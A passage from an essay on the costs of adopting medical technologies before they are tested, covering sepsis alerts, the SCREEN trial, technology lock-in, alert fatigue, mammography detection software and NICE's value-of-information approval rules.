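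The wide ranges reflect the assumptions, and the simulation covered neither sepsis nor ordinary wards. Still, the second scenario matters for crowding out because it shows how an existing tool can make a later one worse, even if its developers do everything else well. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a prediction influenced a patient's care. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals start tracking these patients promptly. Without such a record, later researchers cannot tell which outcomes a model may have changed.

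Successful alerts are unlikely to explain why the first Epic model looked poor in Michigan in 2021, although *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they might explain results like these. Kamran and colleagues point out that the 2021 researchers had excluded stays in which the model could have produced alerts. Their own study included such stays and found almost the same area under the curve, 0.62 compared with 0.63. If successful alerts had been hiding the model's accuracy, the two results should have differed more.

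The general point made by van Amsterdam and colleagues, that accuracy after deployment does not show whether a model helps patients, still holds. In one of their examples, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients predicted to live longest. If the others would have benefited more, they die sooner without it, and the model's predictions look excellent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is calibrated (its predicted risks match the observed rates) both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

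### Correcting the records

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to estimate how accurate a model would have looked if nobody had acted on it. In terms of numbers of patients, their correction for the share of alerts that are right amounts to:

true share = recorded share + (cases prevented / number of alerts)

In the example where the alert prevents 30 cases, the recorded share is 10%. Adding the prevented cases, 30 / 300, gives the correct 20%. Correcting the sensitivity means adding those 30 cases to both the flagged cases and the total, which gives 60 / 100, or 60%.

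Nobody can see which cases an alert prevented, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from the effect of treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. If 120 more patients get early treatment after the alert arrives, and treatment prevents sepsis in a quarter of them, the alert has prevented 30 cases. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. Without correction, a 16-point rise in the probability of treatment made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was.

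The simulations used an accurate treatment effect. A hospital would have to estimate that effect from patients whom doctors had chosen to treat, and it could not test whether the estimate accounted for everything that influenced those choices. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas sepsis models produce a new score every few minutes. It is designed for outcomes that treatment prevents, so it may not remove the false cases created by extra testing.

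Hospitals could avoid most of these assumptions by withholding alerts from a random sample of patients. Ansari and colleagues say this would give accurate estimates but raise ethical concerns once staff rely on the alerts and regard them as standard care. The doctors in the Ontario catheter trial had a similar objection. In both cases, random assignment would have been easier to arrange before the tool came into routine use.

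### The SCREEN trial

Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia did randomise during the rollout. Their trial, SCREEN, tested a simple alert that fires when at least two of three signs appear within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the intervention but chance decides the order. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, describe the plan:

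1. For the first two months, the alert ran silently on all 45 wards.
2. Five randomly chosen wards then switched on visible alerts, after staff had received training.
3. Another five wards followed every two months, until all 45 had visible alerts.
4. Researchers compared deaths in hospital within 90 days between patients admitted to wards with visible alerts and those admitted to wards with silent ones.

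This design suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce an alert everywhere, since no ward has to go without it permanently. Using death as the outcome also avoids the feedback problem, because the main analysis included patients whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis, and extra testing cannot cause a survivor to be recorded as dead.

Most of the silent-alert data come from early in the trial and most of the visible-alert data from late, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the alert. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the Covid-19 pandemic began during the trial. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with silent alerts. The researchers lengthened two of the trial periods and excluded wards while they served as intensive care units.

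Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those with visible alerts died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those with silent alerts. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (plausible range 7% to 23%). If the adjusted estimate is right, the alert prevented about one death for every 206 patients screened.

Preventing one death in every 206 patients would be a large benefit for a simple software alert, even with the training that came with it, though Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls it minuscule. A better objection is that the benefit appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because the later patients were more likely to have Covid-19 or weakened immune systems. But the size of the estimated benefit depends on how well a statistical model separated the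 effect of the alert from that of the pandemic. Sensible Medicine also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so it would have missed patients who went home and died soon afterwards.

There were also signs of harm. Patients on wards with visible alerts had 24% higher adjusted odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. They were less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure. SCREEN provides moderate evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, which is stronger evidence than any study of accuracy could provide. It does not show that Epic's models save lives, because they use different information and a different method.

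The evidence from smaller trials is mostly about how quickly patients were treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one US hospital, in which a warning flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial that randomised groups of patients, 68.4% of the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the control group. Both analyses covered only patients identified as having sepsis. If the alerts affected who received that diagnosis, the groups might not have been fully comparable, a problem that SCREEN avoided.

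### Whether a better alert was kept out

The Epic model was clearly adopted early, as the first step of the claim requires. Hospitals used it widely for about three years before the Michigan validation appeared, and its successor also spread before it was tested across several health systems.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Dependence on alerts prevented the silent comparison Wong and colleagues wanted, and feedback may have altered the records they used instead. But wide use also produced evidence, because researchers could test the first model on hundreds of thousands of patients in hospitals already running it. Epic's second version addressed several faults critics had identified. Running the model silently could have produced much of the same evidence and would have kept the records cleaner.

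For the third step, at least two systems are candidates for a better alert that Epic's model might have kept out. One is TREWS, which researchers studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on its alerts within three hours. The other alerts nurses in an emergency department. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the department introduced it.

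Neither result comes from a randomised trial. Doctors may have responded faster to TREWS alerts for patients who were easier to diagnose and treat. In the emergency department, the death rate among sepsis patients could have fallen simply because alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases. Wong and colleagues say that even Epic's second model is generally less accurate than these systems were in their published results, but those results come from different hospitals and patients. One of the two systems was plausibly better than Epic's first model. There is no documented case of a hospital turning either down because it already had Epic's alert.

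The best evidence of delay is that in August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. The second version was more accurate at all four health systems that tested both, so patients at the organisations still using the first were probably getting worse warnings than they could have had. Those organisations may have lacked the staff or money to switch, or seen no urgency because they already had an alert. Only the last of these reasons would be crowding out, and nobody has established how common it was.

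## Why an adopted tool is hard to replace

Keeping a worse tool, as many users of Epic's first sepsis model did, can make sense for an organisation. Suppose a new alert is worth $50,000 a year more to a hospital than its present one, and replacing the present one costs $200,000. If the hospital expects to use the new alert for three years, the $150,000 gain would not cover the cost of replacement. A hospital with no alert would choose the new one, because it has to pay for installation either way.

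### How a slot fills

Replacing an adopted tool takes money, technical work and training. The hospital's contract for the old tool may have years to run, and its budget for such tools may already be spent. Technicians have to connect the new software to the patient records and often tune it on data from the hospital's own patients, as four health systems did with Epic's second model. Staff have to learn what the new alert means and how to respond.

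Payment and liability can also keep a tool in use. If insurers pay extra for a procedure, a clinic loses income by dropping it. If the profession regards a tool as standard, a doctor who doesn't use it may fear a lawsuit when a patient does badly. US insurers had a similar fear of lawsuits over bone marrow transplants. These pressures apply even when the tool costs almost nothing to remove.

### A head start can beat a better tool

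Some tools also become more valuable as more people use them, because users find faults, developers fix them and experience spreads. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that in these conditions an economy can settle on an inferior technology even though everyone chooses rationally.

In a simple example, a weak tool is worth 10, plus 1 for each earlier adopter. A better tool arrives later and is worth 14, plus 1 for each of its own adopters. People choose in turn, and each takes whichever tool is worth more to them at that moment.

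| Adopters of the weak tool when the better one arrives | Value of the weak tool | Value of the better tool | Next person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 14 | Better tool |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | Weak tool |
| 20 | 30 | 14 | Weak tool |

After five adoptions the weak tool is ahead, and each new adopter increases its lead, so the better tool never gets a user. The weak tool stays ahead if its head start in adopters is greater than the difference in quality divided by the gain from each adopter. Here that is 4 / 1, so any head start of more than four adopters is enough.

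With these numbers, the newcomers are right to choose the weak tool. If the next ten all choose it, they get from 15 for the first up to 24 for the last. If they all chose the better one, they would get from 14 up to 23, so each would be 1 worse off. The loss comes from the order in which the tools arrived. If the better tool had come first, every adopter would have been 4 better off.

Newcomers are worse off with the weak tool if the better tool improves faster as people adopt it. Suppose each adopter adds 2 to the better tool's value. Ten newcomers would then get a total of 230 if they all chose it, compared with 195 from the weak tool. But the first newcomer would still get 15 from the weak tool and only 14 from the better one, so they choose the weak tool, which increases its advantage for the next person.

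In Arthur's model, the two technologies start level and chance gives one of them the lead. With premature deployment, the lead goes to whichever tool came out first. An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), rests on explicit simplifying assumptions. Adopters cannot wait, because their old equipment has worn out. Their returns do not depend on what later adopters do, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices.

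### Early choices decide what gets studied

In Arthur's model, adopters know what each technology is worth when they choose. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) instead models technologies whose merits are uncertain. Each use of a technology then improves it through experience and reduces uncertainty about how good it is, and both effects stop when people stop using it.

Suppose doctors know that an old tool helps 50% of patients. A new one would help 60%, but they try it on only five patients before deciding which to keep. There is a 32% chance that it helps two or fewer of the five. If that happens, the better tool looks worse and the doctors drop it. They go on collecting data on the old tool, but nobody collects the data on the new one that would correct the mistake.

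A central planner can do better than this by paying for early experiments whose benefits go mostly to later users. Cowan found that central control can raise the expected value of the whole process, but that one technology still comes to dominate and may not be the best. Even a sensible planner eventually stops experimenting with a technology that looks worse, because those experiments are costly.

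### Is lasting lock-in rare?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that these models make lock-in look more common than it is. They distinguish three situations that people often confuse. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. Only the third is a real failure, because a better outcome was feasible and people did not take it.

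Liebowitz and Margolis think the third situation should be rare because somebody can usually profit by ending it. In the example where the better tool improves faster, its owner could give the first newcomer a discount slightly larger than 1. The second newcomer would then choose between 16 and 15 and need no discount. The owner could recover the cost from later customers.

They also point to home video recorders, a common example of supposed lock-in. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Betamax's head start did not keep it in the lead once customers could buy VHS machines, which recorded for longer.

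But customers could read the recording time in an advertisement. Nobody can tell whether a sepsis alert saves lives just by using it, so the owner of a better alert may have trouble convincing hospitals, or may not know that it is better. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis propose requires someone who knows which tool is better and can profit from that knowledge, and early use can make this harder to find out.

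The second category is also too forgiving for untested tools, because it treats adopting a useless tool as an unavoidable error if nobody knew the tool was useless. That ignorance is partly a choice. If a modest trial before adoption would have revealed the problem, a better outcome was feasible, and the case belongs in the third category.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior technologies in private markets, but noted that less is known about settings outside markets. Health care is often such a setting, since patients rarely choose the software and an insurer or government usually pays. Their objection to lock-in is persuasive when buyers can judge quality and pay for the product themselves, but much less so for medical tools.

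### Staff attention

Tools also compete for users' attention, which no contract reserves for any of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software produced almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

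Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

If the first of these relationships is causal, adding reminders soon reduces the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit, about the typical number in the study, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. Adding a fourth lowers the acceptance rate to 14%, so the clinician accepts only 0.56 per visit. If the fourth is useless and the clinician always ignores it, acceptances of the three useful ones fall from 0.6 to 0.42. A weak alert can therefore reduce the benefit of better ones without replacing any of them.

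However, the study compared clinicians with each other and did not change how many reminders they saw, so those who received more may have differed in other ways, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain if alerts simply use up attention. An influential earlier review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

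The evidence on whether people tire of an alert over time is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders, but they cite another study in which doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That decline directly affected the collection of evidence.

More recent work mostly supports the idea that alerts compete for attention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of patient-monitor alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately turned alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a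 greater loss of vigilance than those with fewer than ten. That study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews in which some staff said that useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. An alert that everyone ignores may take little attention, but it may also lead staff to ignore a better alert that looks the same.

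Lost attention can probably be recovered. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts after irrelevant ones were removed. Part of that improvement comes from no longer counting the alerts doctors were most likely to override.

### Models that come with the records system

A hospital can avoid much of the work of choosing and connecting a tool by using one that comes with its records software. In the American Hospital Association's (2026) annual survey of AI use in US hospitals, 71% said in 2024 that they used predictive AI linked to their patient records, up from 66% a year earlier. Of these hospitals, 80% had at least some models from their records supplier. About half used models from other companies, and half used models they had built themselves.

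A hospital's choice of records system appears to strongly affect whether it uses predictive AI. Ninety percent of hospitals with the market-leading system used it, compared with 50 percent of those with other systems. Some of this gap probably reflects size and money, because large hospitals and members of hospital groups also used more predictive AI.

A hospital can adopt its supplier's model without comparing it with alternatives. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had developed their own than if they used their supplier's. According to MedTech Dive, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had checked them for accuracy on local data, and 44% for bias. In the 2024 survey, 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy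 and 57% for bias, so testing seems to be getting more thorough.

These figures are weak evidence that suppliers' models keep others out. Many hospitals use models from several sources, so having one from the supplier does not rule out the rest. But these models may serve different purposes. A hospital with the supplier's sepsis alert might still buy another company's billing tool. The survey does not record whether hospitals rejected a better model because they already had one for the same task. A "yes" to the question about testing also does not show how good the test was, or whether the hospital would have removed the model after a poor result.

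### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection, an older type of software for reading mammograms (X-ray images used to look for breast cancer), shows how a payment rule can secure a tool's place in medical practice. The software marks suspicious areas on the image, and a radiologist decides whether to investigate them further. The FDA approved it in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of images.

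Approval alone did little to increase the use of computer-aided detection software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that by 2001 US radiologists used the software for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In a group of US screening registries, 83% of screening mammograms in 2012 were digital images read with the software. The switch from film to digital images made the software easier to use, so payment was probably not the only cause of the increase.

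In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography in ordinary practice. At seven facilities that adopted the software, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a negative result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, and chance could explain the increase. MDedge reports that Fenton's team attributed the software's rapid uptake partly to FDA approval and insurance payments. In Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, Fenton called it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

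A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a smaller rise in false alarms and no change in the share of cancers detected. Lehman and colleagues then examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, after radiologists had had time to get used to the software, and found no benefit on any measure. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected 83% of cancers with it and 90% without it. They were a subgroup, however, and may have used the software for more difficult images. The studies were not randomised, but together they make a large benefit unlikely.

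Even on an optimistic view, the software took up a lot of radiologists' attention. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if it increased the share of cancers detected by 20%, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

Use kept growing for years after the first negative results, and by 2015 the software cost more than $400 million a year. This is close to the third situation that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, since people knew of the problem and a remedy was available. But the software could survive without Arthur's increasing returns. Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, so a clinic that dropped the software would have lost income. Fenton called for an end to Medicare coverage in a commentary in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

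### Whether the old software delayed AI screening

Newer AI has since done well in the kind of randomised trial that the older software never had in the United States. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two forms of screening. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

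| | Older software, United States (Lehman and colleagues) | AI, Sweden (Gommers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | No | Yes |
| Cancers detected, with and without the software | 85.3% and 87.3% | 80.5% and 73.8% |
| Correct negative results, with and without | 91.6% and 91.4% | 98.5% and 98.5% |

The percentages are comparable within each study but not between them, partly because the Swedish trial followed women for longer and so had more time to find missed cancers.

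The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. This is a stricter test than the number of cancers detected, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the trial's preset limit of 20% more for calling AI no worse. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening detects more cancers with less work for radiologists and is unlikely to increase interval cancers by much, but it does not establish that AI reduces them.

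The older software weakened the comparison available in the United States. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it typically used it for 93% of them. In a new US trial against ordinary care, most radiologists in the control group would by then have been using the old software.

European guidelines still called for two radiologists to read each mammogram in 2012, when *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues) reviewed whether the older software could replace one of them. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) had tested the same question in a British randomised trial of 31,057 women. Sweden could therefore compare AI with radiologists working unaided. But its trial doesn't show how much AI would help in the United States, where one radiologist usually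 reads each mammogram, because AI that can replace a second reader may not add much to a radiologist reading alone.

It is much harder to argue that the old software delayed its successor. The Swedish trial began 23 years after the FDA's approval, but the newer AI depends on advances in machine learning that had not been made for much of that time. Money spent on the old software might have paid for earlier research, though insurers would not necessarily have used it that way. Early adoption may even have helped by getting radiologists used to software and showing developers that there was a market.

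The case clearly meets the first step of the claim about early adoption. It partly meets the second, because widespread use shrank the comparison group in one country, but researchers elsewhere could still run fair tests. It gives little support to the third, because early adoption seems to have done the successor little harm. The better-documented harms are the money spent and the false alarms in the years American clinics used the older software.

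## When waiting for evidence is better than adopting now

Medicare raised its payments for mammography software before anyone knew whether the software helped patients. The decision could still have been right, because waiting leaves patients without something that may work. Health economists at the University of York have developed a way to weigh what patients may lose by waiting against the value of the evidence that early adoption can keep researchers from collecting.

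### Lost evidence as a cost of approval

Health systems that use economic evaluation usually approve a treatment if its expected benefits outweigh its costs. *Dangerous omissions* (Griffin, Claxton and colleagues, 2011) argues that this test is incomplete when approval makes research less likely, either by weakening the manufacturer's incentive to pay for a trial or by making a trial seem unethical. Many of the bodies that approve treatments have no power to commission research, so approval is the only decision they control. They should therefore count the loss of evidence for future patients against approval. An earlier conference summary of the argument, *Dangerous Omissions* (Griffin, Claxton and colleagues, 2006), calls decision rules that ignore this loss "too permissive".

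Economists generally compare the two costs in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in a condition that people value half as much counts as half a QALY. They also convert money into QALYs, because a health service that spends more on one treatment has less to spend on other patients. At a rate of £20,000 per QALY, a treatment that costs an extra £10,000 has to add more than half a QALY to do more good than harm overall. The gains below are net of this loss to other patients.

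The value of information is the expected gain from the better decisions that more evidence allows. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to add 0.06 QALYs per patient or to lose 0.04. The average is a gain of 0.01, so without further evidence the health service should use it. A perfect study would show which possibility is true. If the treatment is good, the study does not change the decision. If it is bad, each later patient avoids a loss of 0.04. The chance of a bad result is 50%, so the study is worth 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 QALYs per later patient. A real study is worth less because it leaves some doubt, and a study that could not change the decision would be worth nothing for this purpose.

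A simple version of the approval rule needs five numbers. N patients will need the treatment in all, and n of them will need it before the research reports. The expected gain per patient is b, the research would add v for each later patient, and it costs C. If approval stops the research, the two choices produce:

- Approve now: every patient gets the average gain, for a total of Nb.
- Wait: the first n patients get nothing new, the rest get b + v, and someone pays for the study. The total is (N − n)(b + v) − C.

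Subtracting the first total from the second shows that waiting is better when:

(N − n)v − C > nb

Waiting is better when the research is worth more to later patients, after subtracting its cost, than the treatment would be worth to the patients who have to wait. The table applies this rule to 100,000 patients, 20,000 of whom need treatment before the results are available. The research adds 0.02 QALYs per later patient and costs £6 million, equivalent to 300 QALYs.

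| | Small expected gain | Large expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain per patient (b) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Net value of the research: 80,000 × 0.02 − 300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Health lost by waiting: 20,000 × b | 200 | 2,000 |
| Better choice | Wait | Approve now |

The decision changes when b reaches 0.065. In practice it would probably change at a lower b, because v falls as b rises. A treatment with a large expected gain is usually less likely to turn out harmful, so research on it is less valuable.

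The rule assumes that approval stops the research completely, which few of the cases so far have shown. A partial effect can still justify waiting, provided that the health service would act on the results. With the small expected gain, waiting is better if approval would lower the chance of the research happening by more than about 15 percentage points (200 / 1,300). If approval only slows the research, as probably happened with bone marrow transplants, the loss is 0.02 QALYs for each extra patient who needs treatment before the results arrive. Waiting is then better if there would be more than 10,000 of these patients. If the expected gain is above 0.065 QALYs, waiting is not justified even if approval would stop the research completely.

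### The York checklist

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, turned this reasoning into a checklist for NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It has four possible outcomes: approve the treatment, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. The seven questions are:

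1. Is the treatment cost-effective on current evidence, meaning that its expected net gain is positive?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that the health service could not get back?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could that research go ahead if NICE approved the treatment? (For a treatment that does not look cost-effective, the question is whether the research could go ahead without approval.)
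5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as a future price cut or the arrival of a rival treatment?
6. Is the research worth more than it costs, given how likely it is to happen and how long it will take?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs, including lost evidence and money that the health service cannot recover?

The answers to the early questions can settle the decision. NICE should simply approve a treatment if it looks cost-effective, if approval commits no significant irrecoverable costs, and if more research is not worthwhile. If worthwhile research can continue after approval, NICE should approve the treatment with research. If approval would stop the research, the decision depends on the seventh question, which the rule above simplifies.

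A treatment that does not look cost-effective cannot be approved outright, but it does not have to be rejected. One example is a newer repair for complex bulges in the aorta, in which surgeons place a tailored graft from inside the vessel. Ciani, Epstein and colleagues (2018), in *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, estimated that it costs about £74,600 per QALY gained compared with open surgery, and that it has a 9% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. However, they found no randomised trials, and the odds of dying around the time of the operation, compared with open surgery, were a fifth as high in one study and five times as high in another. Resolving all the uncertainty would be worth up to £11.2 million over ten years, so a short trial could be worth its cost even though the treatment looks like poor value.

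The fifth question matters most in fields that change quickly, because slow research on a product that will soon be replaced is rarely worth waiting for. Suppose a rival replaces the treatment in the first column of the table after 40,000 patients instead of 100,000. Only 20,000 people are then left to benefit from the research, its net value falls from 1,300 QALYs to 100, and approving now becomes the better choice.

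Manufacturers can also affect whether it is better to wait. A lower price raises the expected gain from adopting a treatment, because it leaves more money for other patients' care, and it usually makes the decision less uncertain. A company that knows this has a reason to cut its price or run the trial before launch. But no discount is large enough to justify adopting now if the main doubt is whether the treatment works at all or does harm.

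### Costs that the health service cannot get back

Claxton and colleagues argue that irrecoverable costs can be a reason to wait even when research can continue after approval. These are costs of adoption that the health service cannot get back if it reverses its decision.

Suppose that hospitals need £12 million of machines to treat the 100,000 patients in the first column of the table over ten years. Economists usually spread this cost over all the patients, at £120 each, and the expected gain of 0.01 QALYs per patient already allows for it. If research shows after two years that the treatment is harmful, the hospitals stop using it, but they have already spent £9.6 million on machines for 80,000 patients they will never treat. That money could have bought 480 QALYs elsewhere. The chance of this result is 50%, so the expected loss is 240 QALYs. Immediate approval has an expected gain of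 only 200 QALYs for patients in the first two years, so waiting is slightly better, even though the research would happen either way. The calculation assumes that hospitals would stop using the treatment, which lock-in can prevent.

Claxton and colleagues identify a less obvious irrecoverable cost in treatments that are expensive at first but produce their health benefits over many years. If the later benefits turn out to be small, the health service cannot recover what it spent on patients already treated. For a long-lasting condition, the doctor can avoid this risk by delaying treatment until the research results are available. The argument does not apply to an emergency, when a patient must be treated now or not at all.

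### Enhanced external counterpulsation

Both kinds of irrecoverable cost arise with enhanced external counterpulsation, a treatment for long-term angina. Cuffs around the patient's legs inflate in time with the heartbeat and push blood back towards the heart. A single randomised trial had found better quality of life after 12 months. Researchers asked five clinical experts to estimate how long the improvement lasts.

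On these figures, the treatment costs £4,744 per patient and adds about 0.245 QALYs. The same money would produce 0.237 QALYs elsewhere, so the net gain per patient is small, at just over 0.007 QALYs. Across all the patients the health service would treat over ten years, the net gain totals 1,405 QALYs.

The treatment had only a 43% chance of being cost-effective, but its expected gain was positive because the potential gains were larger than the potential losses. The figures imply that it would add about 25,000 QALYs on average if it was cost-effective and lose about 16,000 if it was not. Resolving all the uncertainty immediately would remove the 57% chance of that loss, so it would be worth up to 9,287 QALYs, or £186 million. Claxton and colleagues assumed that a trial would cost between £1.5 million and £10 million. Most of the value lay in measuring the first year's improvement more precisely,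 so a trial with one year of follow-up could provide much of it.

The machines would cost £170 million, 19% of total spending on the treatment. The average patient would need 14 years to gain enough health to make up for the initial cost. Because this kind of angina is chronic, many patients could have the treatment later if a trial supported it. The table shows the expected gain in QALYs from each decision compared with rejecting the treatment.

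| Decision | Research reports after 3 years | Research reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without research | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approve with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |

Allowing the treatment only in research is the best option in both columns. It beats approval without research mainly because later patients benefit from the evidence. It also beats approval with research, which would produce the same evidence, because it avoids committing money before the results are known. A trial costing £10 million, or 500 QALYs, would not change this ranking.

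These figures favour waiting because they are calculated as if the research will succeed and doctors will follow its results. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the research delivered much less, but the conclusion depends more on the threshold of £20,000 per QALY. NICE's accepted range went up to £30,000. At that threshold, the expected gain rises to 16,334 QALYs, the chance of being cost-effective rises to 70%, and the most that research could be worth falls to 2,774 QALYs, so waiting would be much harder to justify. The recommendation was only hypothetical, because NICE never appraised the treatment.

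### The case for adopting early

Delay harms people who could have benefited, and for some treatments the harm is severe. In the rule, this harm is nb, the health that patients lose while they wait. The argument against waiting is strongest when each patient stands to gain a lot, the research is slow and the illness needs prompt treatment.

Clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent blood clots, shows how the length of a trial can determine whether waiting is worthwhile. Claxton and colleagues reconsidered NICE's decision to recommend it, together with aspirin, for up to a year in people with certain acute heart problems. The main uncertainty was its effect on deaths, which only a randomised trial was likely to settle, and one was unlikely to be possible after approval. Compared with approval, restricting the drug to research would have gained about 1,300 QALYs if the trial had reported in two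 years, but would have lost 4,700 if it had taken seven. The break-even point was three years. Approval was also better if a trial would take one year but had only a 50% chance of reporting. Since a trial that was quick and certain enough seemed unlikely, the analysis favoured immediate approval.

The harm from delaying treatment is partly a reason to run faster trials. RECOVERY needed about ten weeks to show that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. When research is that fast, waiting for results affects fewer patients, so even a promising treatment may be worth withholding outside a trial.

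Early adoption can also produce knowledge that a trial cannot. Rare or late side effects may appear only after many people have had a treatment, and doctors may need experience to use it well or to learn whom it helps most. *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies with, without, or only in research* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) allows approval with research for this reason, even when a treatment does not look cost-effective. The need for early use changes v, because waiting no longer provides the evidence. Suppose the expected result is a loss of 0.01 QALYs per patient, and that only wide use can produce evidence with a net value of 1,300 QALYs to later patients. Treating the first 20,000 patients would lose 200 QALYs, which is less than the evidence would gain for later patients.

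This argument holds only for questions that wide use can answer. Wide use of convalescent plasma increased v for safety but probably slowed the trials that could show whether it worked.

Some decisions are inexpensive to reverse. A hospital that gets little from a software alert can switch it off, whereas it cannot get its money back for an unwanted machine. Inexpensive reversal removes the irrecoverable cost, which otherwise has to be added separately to the simple rule. If research can also continue, approval with research is better than waiting, because the health service can give patients the expected gain now and stop later if the results are bad. But the ability to stop has little value if stopping is politically difficult, or if approval prevents anyone from finding out that they should stop. Inexpensive reversal therefore doesn't answer Griffin and colleagues' main argument, which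 is about losing the evidence.

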